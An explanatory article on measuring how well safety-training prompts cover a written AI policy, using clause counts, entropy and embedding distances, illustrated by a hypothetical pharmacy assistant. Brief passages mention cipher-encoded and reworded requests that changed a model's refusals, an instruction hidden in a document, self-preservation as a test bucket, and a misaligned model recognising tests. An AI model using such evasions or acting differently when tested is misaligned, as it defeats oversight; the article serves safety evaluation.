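# Measuring how well a training prompt set covers a written safety policy

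## Written safety policies, training prompts and what coverage means

A safety policy is a document that sets out what an AI model must refuse, what it may answer and what it should do in difficult cases. Developers also call it a specification or a constitution. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec and keeps more detailed policies for internal use. Developers train a language model to follow the policy using prompts, which are example requests that call for the behaviour the policy requires. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, and afterwards the model usually works without being given the document.

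Coverage is the share of a policy's scope that the training prompts represent, under a stated measure. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors", and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations that the training did not contain. A developer therefore has to work out how much a set of prompts leaves out and how much the omissions matter. The natural unit for this work is the clause, meaning one separately testable requirement in the policy.

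### Context distillation

A developer could include the policy text in every request, but it would take up room in the context window (the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once) and require extra computation each time. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced an alternative called context distillation. The model answers prompts with the text in view, and the developer then trains it to give the same answers without the text. According to the history in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), that early case used a short text of fourteen conversations in which an assistant always behaved as desired.

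Let C be the policy text, x₁ to xₙ the training prompts and y an answer. Let p₀ be the original model and pθ the model in training. Training then minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL( p₀(y | xᵢ, C) ‖ pθ(y | xᵢ) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they coincide. The original model, with the policy in view, plays the "teacher", and the model in training, without it, plays the "student".

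The policy text does not determine the prompts in this formula. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, list the distribution of inputs as something the developer must supply, along with the templates for the teacher's and the student's prompts. They also measured how much of the instructions' effect remains after distillation. On ten language tasks, the student initially scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them, on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions, which closed about three quarters of the gap.

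### Deliberative alignment, step by step

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024) describes how OpenAI applied this idea to the safety policies of its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The method starts from a collection of prompts. Each is a conversation, sometimes of several turns, that ends with a user message and is labelled with a safety category such as harassment, illicit behaviour, regulated advice or self-harm.

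The prompt's label determines which policy text accompanies it. For each category, the researchers write a version of the policy, called spec(category), that gives full detail on that category and only high-level information on the others. They do this mainly because the detailed policies for all categories together would not fit in the context window. The detailed policy for one category is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

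A model with no safety training then receives the prompt, the tailored policy and an instruction to cite only the relevant passages. It writes a chain of thought and an answer. A second model, the judge, sees the same policy text and scores each result several times. The researchers keep the lowest score, because the judge may miss a fault in any single run, and discard the weak results. They then remove the policy and fine-tune the model on the original prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Because the chain of thought cites the policy, the model learns to recall the relevant passages along with the decision. Older methods such as Constitutional AI used the written principles to produce revised answers or preference labels, but did not include the text of the principles in the training data.

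In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts and the judge supplies a reward. These prompts also have category labels. The judge again has access to the policy but no longer receives the chain of thought.

Prompts are therefore used twice, and each time someone has to select and label them. OpenAI's short summary, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), lists the inputs as safety specifications and "safety-categorized prompts", with no human-written answers. The labels matter less than the prompts, and Guan and colleagues call the labels helpful but not essential. But if a prompt is labelled wrongly, the model writes its answer with only a summary of the policy that applies.

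The procedure does put policy knowledge into the weights. On prompts that called for a refusal, the trained model's chain of thought referred to the correct category 75 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a model without safety training. However, the test only checked for the correct category, and a category contains many clauses.

Later methods change the answers but still depend on prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of GPT-5, in which the model still answers with the policy in view and then trains without it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) distils a safety instruction using texts from three existing datasets, two of which were collected for detecting hate speech. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trains the model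 only to check its own answers against the specification, but prompts are still needed to produce those answers.

### A pharmacy assistant, and the clause without a prompt

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain writes a five-clause policy for its online assistant, and its developers collect 100 training prompts, each of which requires the assistant to apply one clause.

| Clause | Requirement | Training prompts |
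|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no doses above the maximum on the label | 60 |
| 2 | Give no help with forging prescriptions | 25 |
| 3 | Answer questions on side effects | 10 |
| 4 | Direct users at risk to help | 5 |
| 5 | Disclose no other customer's data | 0 |

If the developers use context distillation, the student may not learn clause 5 even when all five clauses are in the teacher's context. In the formula above, the policy C affects training only through the teacher's answers to the 100 prompts. If deleting clause 5 would leave those answers unchanged, the quantity to be minimised would not change either, and training would produce the same student.

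In practice the answers would change slightly. The teacher might mention customer data in passing while it reasons about a forged prescription, although OpenAI's template discourages such digressions. The model may also have picked up the norm before any safety training, which is how Guan and colleagues explain part of the 27 percent above, or it may generalise from the refusals it did learn. Developers can't control any of these indirect routes by writing the clause more carefully.

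Some direct evidence shows that the choice of prompts shapes what a model learns from an instruction. Snell and colleagues gave four classification tasks an index number each and trained students to perform the task when they received its number. One student was trained on each number only with texts from that task's own source, while another was trained on every number with texts from all four sources. When given the right number, they did about equally well, at 68 and 70 percent. The researchers then paired texts with the wrong number, so that a student following the number should no longer perform the task that the text came from. The narrowly trained student still performed that task correctly 61 percent of the time, against 16 percent for the other, because it had tied the instruction to the kind of text. Index numbers are quite different from safety rules, and the model dates from 2022,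 but training on a clause could fail in the same way if its prompts all look alike.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) provide a second case in *Doc-to-LoRA*, using factual passages instead of policies. When they distilled a passage into a small model using the same question they later tested it on, the model reached 98.8 percent of the score it achieved with the passage in its context. With machine-generated questions about the passage, it reached 50.6 percent from 20 questions, 60.1 percent from 50 and 65.0 percent from 100. What the model could retrieve from the same passage depended heavily on which questions were used in training.

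*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a mathematics experiment that kept the training material at about 64,000 worked solutions but varied the number of distinct problems behind them from 500 to 16,000. Average accuracy hardly changed across four base models and five benchmarks. The smaller sets were random samples from the same collection, so 500 problems would have contained roughly the same mix of topics as 16,000. For the pharmacy, this suggests that another 60 dosing questions might add very little. The experiment didn't deliberately remove any topic, so it doesn't show whether the zero in the last row matters.

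### Four things a prompt set can cover

A policy's clauses are the most obvious thing for a prompt set to cover, but category labels can hide clauses that have no prompts. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, as Guan and colleagues excerpt it, has separate entries for summarising or translating text about wrongdoing, for confessions, for instructions that facilitate non-violent wrongdoing and for instructions that facilitate violence. A set of a thousand prompts labelled "illicit behaviour" could miss any one of these entries.

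A single clause can cover several situations. The self-harm policy in the same paper has one entry for personal intent, which covers stated wishes, pressure from other people, ongoing behaviour and past attempts with no sign of recovery. The pharmacy's 60 dosing prompts might all come from adults asking about painkillers for themselves, although clause 1 also covers a parent asking about a child or a customer taking two products with the same active ingredient.

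The same situation can also appear in many forms, such as another language, a long role-play or a request spread over several turns. One of OpenAI's examples is a question about untraceable payments, written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The cipher doesn't change what the policy requires, but it may change the model's response considerably. Wording alone can also change the response. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a request for the same details with a slightly more suspicious tone.

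Finally, a set can cover one or both sides of the line between refusing and answering. A boundary pair tests this with two prompts on the same topic, one that the policy requires the model to refuse and one that it requires the model to answer. For clause 1, one customer could ask for the maximum dose on the label and another could ask how far above it he can safely go. The two pyrotechnics requests are not a boundary pair, because they ask for the same information and differ only in form. If all 60 dosing prompts call for a refusal, a model that refuses every question about doses fits the training data perfectly but over-refuses, meaning that it refuses prompts the policy permits. Some policies define more than two kinds of response. GPT-5's training distinguishes a direct answer, a limited answer that stays at a general level, and a refusal with alternatives. The pharmacy's clause 4 also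 requires something other than a plain answer or a plain refusal.

These four things multiply, so five clauses with ten situations, six forms and two sides each would give 600 combinations. A set of 100 prompts could cover at most a sixth of them. Any practical measure of coverage therefore has to leave out some of the distinctions, and measures differ in which ones they leave out.

### Violations, and prompts unlike the training data

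The violation rate is the share of test prompts on which the model's response breaks the policy, or v/m if v of m prompts produce a violation. A model's response to the same prompt can vary, so testers often sample several. Yuan and colleagues sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts and had a model grade each response as safe or unsafe under the policy for the prompt's category.

A violation rate depends on both the model and the test prompts. Guan and colleagues used an automated grader with access to the policies to check o1's responses for violations. The grader passed 90 percent of responses to difficult requests from real traffic and 99 percent of responses to toxic conversations from a public collection, so the violation rates were 10 percent and 1 percent. Published figures usually count only unsafe output and report over-refusal separately. The pharmacy needs to be careful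 with this separation because some over-refusals also violate its policy. Refusing to discuss side effects is an over-refusal that breaks clause 3, which requires an answer, while refusing to state a dose within the label's maximum is one that breaks none of the five clauses.

Test prompts are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source than the safety training prompts, so that topic, form or setting differs in a stated way. The model may well have met similar text outside the safety training set. Guan and colleagues built one such test by removing all non-English and encoded prompts from the safety data, although the model had seen other languages and encodings in its earlier training. For the pharmacy, a request for a neighbour's prescription history would differ in topic from all 100 prompts. A dosing question in Polish would differ in form if the training prompts were all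 in English. An instruction hidden in a document that the assistant has to summarise would differ in setting. A claim that a model copes with unfamiliar prompts is hard to check without a statement of how they differ from the training prompts.

The pharmacy's developers can compute several coverage figures for their 100 prompts and can also probe the finished model clause by clause. For each measure, they need to know which of the clauses, situations, forms and sides it captures, and whether a better figure predicts a lower violation rate on prompts unlike the ones they trained on.

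## Counting training prompts by clause and category

The most direct way for developers to measure coverage is to split the policy into clauses, decide which clauses each prompt tests, and count the prompts for each clause. Audits of published policies also start by splitting the policy into clauses. Two teams with the same policy and prompts can get quite different counts, because splitting the policy and labelling the prompts both require judgement.

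### The prompt-by-clause table

A rule such as "answer questions on side effects and direct users at risk to help" needs splitting into two clauses, since a model could follow one half and break the other. For each prompt, the labeller then marks each clause 1 if the model needs it to respond correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Four rows of the pharmacy's table could look like this, with the totals for all 100 prompts at the bottom.

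| Prompt | Clause 1 (doses) | Clause 2 (forgery) | Clause 3 (side effects) | Clause 4 (users at risk) | Clause 5 (customer data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label says four tablets a day. Can I take six? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How do I change the date on a prescription? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does this antihistamine cause drowsiness? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I took a double dose an hour ago and feel faint. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
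| Total for all 100 prompts | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Let nⱼ be the total for clause j and K the number of clauses. Clause coverage with a minimum of m prompts is then

C(m) = (number of clauses with nⱼ ≥ m) / K

Four of the pharmacy's five clauses have at least one prompt, so C(1) is 80 percent. Coverage falls to 60 percent with a minimum of 10 prompts per clause, and to 40 percent with a minimum of 20. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developers report the minimum with it.

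Balance needs a second formula. Let pⱼ be clause j's share of the total, nⱼ / Σₖ nₖ. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where an empty clause contributes zero. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. H equals zero when every prompt tests the same clause, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all clauses have equal shares. Few people have a feel for nats, so it helps to convert the result into exp(H), the effective number of clauses. This is the number of equally filled clauses that would have the same entropy. For the pharmacy,

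H = 0.306 + 0.347 + 0.230 + 0.150 = 1.03 nats

and exp(1.03) is about 2.8. The prompts are spread about as evenly as if they covered 2.8 clauses equally, out of five.

One prompt set can have higher clause coverage than another but fewer effective clauses. A set with 96 dosing prompts and one prompt for each of the other clauses has 100 percent clause coverage but only 1.25 effective clauses. A set with 25 prompts for each of the first four clauses has 4.0 effective clauses but no prompts on customer data. Adding a clause with no prompts to a policy leaves H unchanged, so the effective number has to be compared with K. The row of totals is more useful to a developer than either summary because it shows which clauses are empty.

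In the pharmacy's set, each prompt tests exactly one clause. A prompt in which a customer asks for a stranger's prescription history to forge a prescription would test clauses 2 and 5 together, so its row would contain two 1s. With prompts like this, the shares pⱼ are shares of labels rather than of prompts, and a few long prompts that touch every clause can raise the coverage figure a lot. A model may not learn as much about a clause from a prompt in which another clause already determines the answer. A cautious labeller might count a prompt towards a clause only when deleting that clause would change the correct response.

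The same formulas work for categories, with each column representing a category such as harassment or illicit behaviour. Category counts take less work because developers often already have the labels, but they don't show which clauses have no prompts.

### Errors in splitting the policy

A policy of several thousand words takes a long time to split by hand. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, automated the work with a system called POLARIS, which turns policy text into logical rules and then writes test queries from the rules. They applied it to 16 policies from nine AI companies and to the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A language model first breaks each statement into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules. It then extracts who acts, what they do and to what. "Do not compromise the privacy of others"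 becomes

∀p ∀x ∀y (User(x) ∧ Person(y) ∧ Privacy(p, y) → F(Compromise(x, p)))

In words, no user x may compromise any private matter p belonging to another person y. The F marks a prohibition. POLARIS keeps a link from each query to the rule it came from, and this link serves as a label in the prompt-by-clause table.

A judge model rated an average of 92.06 percent of translations as logically correct across 13 policy sources, with short and long policies weighted equally. Scores ranged from 77.78 percent for a Chinese regulation on synthetic media to 100 percent for five sources. At the average rate, about four rules in a 50-rule policy would be translated incorrectly. Human experts checked only an earlier step, the extraction of entities from clauses. Two experts labeled the entities in 50 clauses, and the automatic extraction matched their labels exactly 84.7 percent of the time, or 90.1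 percent when a model accepted synonyms.

A mistranslated rule can affect the coverage score. One rule in the collection forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. If the translation dropped the exception, a prompt that the policy permits would count as a test of the prohibition. POLARIS also discards rules that fail an automatic consistency check. This keeps bad rules out of the tests, but if a developer then counted only the surviving rules, the clauses behind the discarded ones would drop out of the denominator and the coverage score would rise.

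A policy can be correctly split into clauses in more than one way. The pharmacy could divide clause 1 into separate clauses for adults, for children and for customers who take two products with the same active ingredient. If all 60 dosing prompts come from adults taking one product, only four of the seven clauses then have prompts, and clause coverage drops from 80 to 57 percent without any change to the prompts. If the developers instead merged clauses 2 and 5 into one clause on misuse of prescriptions and records, coverage would rise to 100 percent. The entropy stays at 1.03 nats in both cases. Because coverage depends on how the policy is split, figures from different policies, or from versions of the same policy, are hard to compare.

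Lu and colleagues define clause coverage as the share of rules with at least one violating query, so one query per rule is enough to score 100 percent. They report that score for POLARIS on all 13 sources. They scored older collections of harmful prompts in the same way, and several of these also did well. AIR-Bench 2024, which its developers built from risk categories in regulations and company policies, reached 100 percent on nine of the 13 sources. The measure does identify thin collections. MaliciousInstruct, for example, covered only 37.5 percent of the rules in Mistral's terms. But most sets above a certain size reach 100 percent, and the measure can't distinguish between them. Lu and colleagues also compute a separate score from the distances between queries.

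It also matters whether the one query tests its rule. Lu and colleagues give examples of clauses missing from other collections. In one, the query for a rule against extracting content from Mistral's products asks how to make counterfeit money. The query is also linked to a rule about illegal acts, which fits it much better. Over the whole pipeline, 92.9 percent of queries complied with the policy targets, compared with 88.9 percent when a model wrote queries straight from the policy text, so the logical rules added only four percentage points.

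All of these queries ask for something forbidden. Clause 3 of the pharmacy's policy requires an answer, so no customer's question can violate it. A count of violating queries would need a different definition for clauses like this one. For every clause, it would also leave out the permitted query in each boundary pair.

### Errors in labelling the prompts

When the prompts already exist, someone has to label them, usually a model if the set is large. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works in a tool built at Apple for designing AI policies. The researchers had a language model label 400 messages for each of ten concepts that safety experts had briefly defined, such as "cyber-bullying" and "general medical advice". They then compared a sample of the labels with one author's judgement. Accuracy averaged 85.8 percent. The model found 99.2 percent of the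 true matches in the sample (recall), but only 67.2 percent of the matches it reported were correct (precision). The recall figure is probably too high, because the sample included nearly all of the reported matches but only about one in twenty of the reported non-matches, where any missed cases would be.

Some of the disagreement comes from the concepts, because a policy that uses phrases like "severe family conditions" will produce some disagreement about labels whoever does the labelling. A second author labelled the same cases, and the two humans had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's kappa with them was 0.67 and 0.73.

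High recall with low precision suits a tool that proposes cases for a person to review, which is how Lam and colleagues use it, but it is a poor fit for counting coverage. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks one prompt in a hundred as a test of clause 5. None of the pharmacy's 100 prompts actually tests that clause, but the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and a single false label raises clause coverage from 80 to 100 percent. Requiring at least three prompts per clause cuts the chance of this error to about 8 percent, but the risk grows with the size of the prompt set. With 1,000 prompts, the labeller would produce about ten false labels for clause 5, and a minimum of three would offer almost no protection.

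Labelling errors affect balance less than coverage. If one dosing prompt is mistakenly assigned to clause 5, the effective number of clauses rises from 2.8 to 3.0. Developers can fix most of the problem by reading every prompt that the labeller assigned to the emptiest clauses, which is quick because there are few of them. Missed labels affect coverage less in a large set, since a clause with 60 real prompts still counts as covered if the labeller overlooks half of them.

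### Writing prompts from the clauses

Developers can avoid labelling by choosing a clause first and generating prompts for it. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that IBM Research has released for this. Each entry in their policy format describes one risk and lists what a reply may and may not contain. The format lets organisations govern the same risk differently. In the paper's example for a tourism assistant, the entry for places where adults may drink forbids helping minors to get beer, and the entry for places that prohibit alcohol forbids recommending bars to anyone.

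The pipeline first uses a template to turn the policy entry into instructions for a language model, which writes requests that should violate the entry, guided by a few examples. A filter based on word overlap removes duplicates, and a second model, Granite Guardian, keeps only the requests it classifies as unsafe under the policy. The first model then writes a safe response using the list of permitted content, and Granite Guardian discards any response that isn't safe. The process repeats until it has produced the number of examples the developer asked for. A pharmacy could therefore ask for 20 prompts for each of its five clauses and get 100 percent clause coverage and exactly 5.0 effective clauses.

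Baracaldo and colleagues found that, for some types of risk, open models struggled to write requests that broke the policy. An earlier version of the pipeline, which did not use the policy, produced harmless prompts in these cases without any warning. The newer version makes the shortfall visible, and the researchers dealt with it by supplying more example requests. A developer counting prompts by clause therefore can't assume that each prompt tests the clause it was requested for. A second labeller who doesn't know which clause was requested should check at least a sample.

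The researchers report that the filter also removed benign samples that resembled malicious requests. Those samples are errors in a set meant to contain only violations, but they are close to what a developer would want for the permitted half of a boundary pair. A pipeline that discards them can fill every column of the table with prompts that all call for a refusal.

Entries can be too coarse to serve as clauses. The entry on minors and beer has four separate lines of forbidden content, including ways around age checks and encouragement to drink, and twenty prompts for the entry could all concern age checks. The list of entries also changed when Baracaldo and colleagues gave 102 draft policies to a group of legal, security and AI specialists. After discussion, the specialists reduced them to 80, mainly by removing duplicates and regrouping the rest. The denominator for a coverage figure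 would have been about a quarter larger with the first list than with the second.

Choosing the clause before generating matters because models don't spread their output evenly on their own. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for messages in the style of Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups, and let the model pick which of 20 groups each message belonged to. In 500 samples, its messages covered only 14 of the groups (a caption in the paper gives 60 percent, which would be 12). The base version of the same model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, covered 19. If all 20 groups had been equally likely, the chance of missing even one in 500 samples would be less than one in a billion.

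Discussion groups aren't policy clauses, and this was one model from 2024. But a developer who pastes a whole policy into a model's context and asks for a thousand varied prompts is doing much the same thing. Zhu and colleagues wanted equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails for a classification task, and got them by specifying the class for each message. Specifying the clause for each prompt is likewise safer, but it evens out only the number of prompts per clause. The model still chooses the situations and wording within each clause.

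Prompts collected from real customers include situations that no generator would produce, but customers ask about some clauses so rarely that even a large collection may contain nothing on them. It seems sensible to label the collected prompts by clause first, then generate prompts for the clauses that have few or none.

### Crossing clauses with other dimensions

The table so far has only one kind of column. Engineers who test self-driving cars work with several dimensions, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, and use a method called coverage-driven verification to organise the combinations. *Coverage driven alignment*, a post from the blog of the chief technology officer at Foretellix, which works on testing self-driving cars, proposes using the method in alignment training. The dimensions it suggests include the type of temptation an AI system faces, the system's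 role, the severity of the situation and the constitutional principle at stake. A combination of values, such as the temptation of profit for an AI that runs a company, is called a bucket.

The developers write a few training texts for each bucket, train the model, test it and record the failures by bucket. Where they find failures, they add training material for the surrounding area and test again. Coverage for a bucket is the number of times that tests have exercised it, relative to the number planned. The post includes a small table to show what the output could look like:

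| Bucket | Tests run, as a share of those planned | Share of tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| A company-running AI tempted by profit | 23% | 0.5% |
| An assistant tempted to preserve itself | 100% | 1.1% |
| A research AI tempted by its reputation | 95% | 5.2% |

These numbers are made up, but they show why coverage and failure rates should be reported together. The first row has the lowest failure rate but also the fewest tests, so its rate is the least reliable.

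The number of buckets grows very quickly as dimensions are added. The pharmacy's clauses, situations, forms and sides give 600 full combinations. The post recommends starting with single dimensions or pairs and choosing the remaining values at random. If the ten situations apply to every clause, the pharmacy's four dimensions form six pairs with a total of 182 buckets. Each prompt falls into six of these buckets, one for each pair, and 60 well-chosen prompts would be enough to cover them all. Adding two more dimensions with five values each would multiply the full combinations by 25, to 15,000, but raise the number of pair buckets only to 437.

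The assistant might fail on a question in Polish about exceeding the dose for a child, even if it handles questions with any two of those three features. A set that fills all 182 pair buckets could easily lack prompts that combine all three. The post suggests crossing more dimensions where tests show strong interactions, and relying on random variation elsewhere.

The author calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result". His experience is with cars, and he describes the application to AI as reasoning by analogy. He considers the number of scenarios the smaller difficulty, because sampling can deal with it. He worries more about "dimension explosion". An AI that runs companies could face an open-ended range of businesses and strategies, so developers couldn't list the dimensions in advance, let alone their values. His tentative suggestions include a separate map for each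 kind of business and a map organised by mechanisms of harm.

His other caveats apply to any count. The tests can only find what their checks detect. Failure rates also mean much less against an adversary who looks for the one bucket that fails and returns to it every time, so he expects the method to help more with accidents than with deliberate attacks. A capable model that is already misaligned might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (August 2026) discusses the map again, still as a proposal, and adds that developers should look for missing situations and keep verification independent.

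### Requests that no clause governs

The same author distinguishes two kinds of fault. In an implementation bug, the map has a bucket for the problem but the developers undertrained it. In a specification bug, the written policy never addressed the problem. Clause coverage can reveal only implementation bugs, because its denominator includes only written clauses. For example, the pharmacy's policy does not mention customers who want to replace a prescribed medicine with a herbal remedy. A prompt on that subject would have a 0 in every column, and clause coverage could still be 100 percent.

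Rows of zeros are therefore worth reading, and the tool that Lam and colleagues built is largely for finding them. The designer starts with a collection of cases, each a model input and its output. The tool plots them so that similar texts lie close together, then overlays the designer's concepts and the if-then rules that use them. In the paper's example, a designer notices a cluster of cases about disputed territories that no concept or rule covers. The designer defines a concept for them, finds similar cases and writes a rule that asks for a neutral tone. The tool can also suggest missing concepts by having a language model summarise the cases that existing concepts don't capture.

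The researchers tried this with 12 safety specialists at Apple and 400 messages with machine-written summaries. When the specialists worked from the existing list of harm categories, four of them found no gaps and thought the list was comprehensive. With the tool, all 12 found gaps, and together they wrote 24 new policies. One of these stops a summariser from hiding a threat that the recipient needs to know about. All participants used the list first and the tool second, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Lam and colleagues say the design doesn't support firm quantitative conclusions about outcomes.

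A separate test better shows how much such a search misses. The researchers took a public collection of attacks on language models with 18 labelled concepts, hid eight of the concepts, and checked whether the suggestion method would propose them. A single run recovered 40.0 percent of the hidden concepts on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5 percent. The method repeatedly failed to recover adult content and misinformation, perhaps because the instructions asked for harms and these seemed less obviously harmful. Running the search several times is worthwhile, but finding no gaps doesn't show that the policy is complete. The search also can't find a gap that none of the collected cases touches.

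### Whether the clauses should have equal shares

Entropy is highest when every clause has an equal share of the prompts, but there's no strong reason to think a policy needs equal shares. Under equal balance, splitting a clause in two gives its content two shares of the prompts instead of one, even though the policy requires nothing new. Some clauses are also much easier for a model to follow than others, and some matter far more when the model gets them wrong.

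Alternatively, developers can give each clause a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to one, and define weighted coverage as the total weight of the covered clauses. The weights could reflect the share of real requests that involve each clause or the harm that violating it would cause. The table shows invented weights of both kinds for the pharmacy. The last row shows how many of the pharmacy's 100 prompts the developers would have to replace to match each target exactly.

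| Clause | Prompts | Equal weights | By use | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doses | 60 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 2. Forgery | 25 | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Side effects | 10 | 20% | 55% | 5% |
| 4. Users at risk | 5 | 20% | 2% | 30% |
| 5. Customer data | 0 | 20% | 2% | 25% |
| Weighted coverage | | 80% | 98% | 75% |
| Prompts to replace | | 45 | 47 | 50 |

When clauses are weighted by use, the empty clause barely affects the score. Customers rarely ask for other people's data, so the set scores 98 percent despite having no prompts for that clause. A company can measure the weights after launch, and *Coverage driven alignment* recommends monitoring which buckets real use falls into and adjusting training and tests to match. A new product has no use to measure yet. Rare requests can also matter, because an attacker who wants customer data will ask for it even if most people don't.

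Weighting by harm gives priority to rare, serious clauses, but the weights are matters of opinion and a small group usually has to supply them. In Baracaldo and colleagues' exercise, a single approver with authority in the organisation made the final decisions and rejected some draft policies because the risk didn't need mitigating in that setting, which amounts to giving that risk a weight of zero. Harm weights can also leave too few prompts for the clauses that prevent over-refusal. In the table, clause 3 receives 5 percent of the prompts, although it governs more than half of what customers ask about.

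A third option is to start with equal weights and then shift prompts towards the clauses that the trained model breaks most often. This resembles the testing loop in coverage-driven verification, which aims to reduce risk as much as possible for a given effort. This option requires enough tests per clause to estimate a failure rate, so it can't guide the first round of training.

For the pharmacy, the developers could reasonably compromise by setting a minimum number of prompts for every clause, applied to both the refusing and the answering side if the clause has both, and distributing the rest by harm. With a minimum of ten per clause, clauses 4 and 5 together need 15 more prompts, and the developers could take all 15 from the 60 on dosing. They can only guess at the right minimum until experiments show how a model's violation rate on a clause changes as the number of prompts for it rises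 from zero.

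## Measuring coverage by the distance between prompts

Measures based on distance can show whether the pharmacy's 60 dosing prompts are different questions or rewordings of the same one, which counting prompts by clause can't. They treat each prompt as a point in space and check how much of that space the training prompts occupy. Most of them need no clause labels. Few of these measures come from safety training. Wu notes in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) that researchers have studied data coverage mainly for models that write code. Developers therefore have to borrow methods from work on test sets and on the diversity of text collections.

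### Embeddings and cosine distance

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine distance between two embeddings u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

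The embedding model determines which prompts count as similar. A model trained on English might place a dosing question in Polish far from its English translation, while a multilingual model would probably place the two close together. The same prompt set could then have a gap in Polish under the first model but not the second.

### Nearest-neighbour coverage

This measure needs a reference set, which is a collection of prompts representing the requests that the training set ought to cover. Let r₁ to r_M be the reference prompts and x₁ to xₙ the training prompts. A reference prompt counts as covered if at least one training prompt lies within a chosen distance τ of it:

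Coverage(τ) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ minᵢ d(rⱼ, xᵢ) ≤ τ ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The table uses invented distances to show how this could work for five reference prompts at the pharmacy.

| Reference prompt | Nearest training prompt | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Does this antihistamine make you sleepy? | Does this antihistamine cause drowsiness? | 0.10 |
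| What is the most ibuprofen the label lets me take in a day? | How much more ibuprofen than the label's maximum can I take in a day? | 0.15 |
| My son is six. Can he have double the dose on the bottle? | The label says four tablets a day. Can I take six? | 0.45 |
| What has my neighbour been prescribed? | How do I change the date on a prescription? | 0.55 |
| How far over the limit can I go? (asked in Polish) | The label says four tablets a day. Can I take six? | 0.75 |

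Coverage is 40 percent at τ = 0.4, 60 percent at 0.5 and 80 percent at 0.6. At 0.6, the question about the neighbour counts as covered because a prompt about forgery lies near it, even though clause 5, on customer data, has no training prompts. Adding training prompts can raise the score but never lower it, so a comparison between sets of different sizes favours the larger one.

The reference prompts could be real customer requests, but a new product has none, and even an established one would have few for the rare clauses. Developers could instead have a language model write reference prompts for each clause. If the same model also wrote the training prompts, the two sets will probably resemble each other, and coverage will look better than it is. Public collections of harmful requests are more independent, but they would contain almost nothing on side effects, which the pharmacy's clause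 3 requires the assistant to discuss.

A mixture of these sources seems best. Each reference prompt should have a clause label so that the developers can compute a score for each clause. They should also keep the reference set separate from their held-out probes, because a probe no longer tests the model on unfamiliar material once they write training prompts to fill the gaps around it.

### The density-weighted score in POLARIS

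Large numbers of near-duplicates in the reference set also distort an unweighted share. If 90 of 100 reference prompts are almost the same question about painkillers and the other ten are on different subjects, a training set that covers only the painkiller question scores 90 percent. Lu and colleagues call this density bias, and the distance-based score in their POLARIS system corrects for it by giving isolated prompts more weight.

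Their score compares a generated test set with an existing benchmark, so it involves no training prompts. For each benchmark prompt bᵢ, let s(bᵢ) be the cosine distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within the same benchmark, with k = 15. Then

wᵢ = s(bᵢ) / Σⱼ s(bⱼ)

Coverage(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[ min_g d(bᵢ, g) ≤ τ ]

where g runs over the generated queries. A prompt in a dense cluster has a close 15th neighbour and gets a small weight, while an isolated prompt gets a large one. The weights add up to one. A second score, novelty, reverses the two sets. It is one minus the benchmark's coverage of the generated queries, with weights based on density among those queries.

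A developer can adapt the score to training data by replacing the benchmark with the reference prompts and the generated queries with the training prompts. In the painkiller example, suppose the 15th neighbour lies 0.1 away for each of the 90 similar prompts and 0.6 away for each of the other ten. The two groups then have total distances of 9 and 6, and coverage falls from 90 percent to 9/15, or 60 percent. The adapted novelty score is the weighted share of training prompts that lie far from every reference prompt. These prompts are worth reading because they either reveal situations that the reference set lacks or have nothing to do with the policy.

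The weighting can overcount near-duplicates. In a group of 15, each prompt has only 14 close neighbours, so its 15th-nearest neighbour lies outside the group and it gets the weight of an isolated prompt. Fifteen copies of one odd request would count about fifteen times as much as a single odd request, so developers should remove near-duplicates first. Nonsense prompts also get large weights because nothing lies near them. Lu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 30 and found that the scores hardly changed for most benchmarks. The main exception was MasterKey, probably because it is small.

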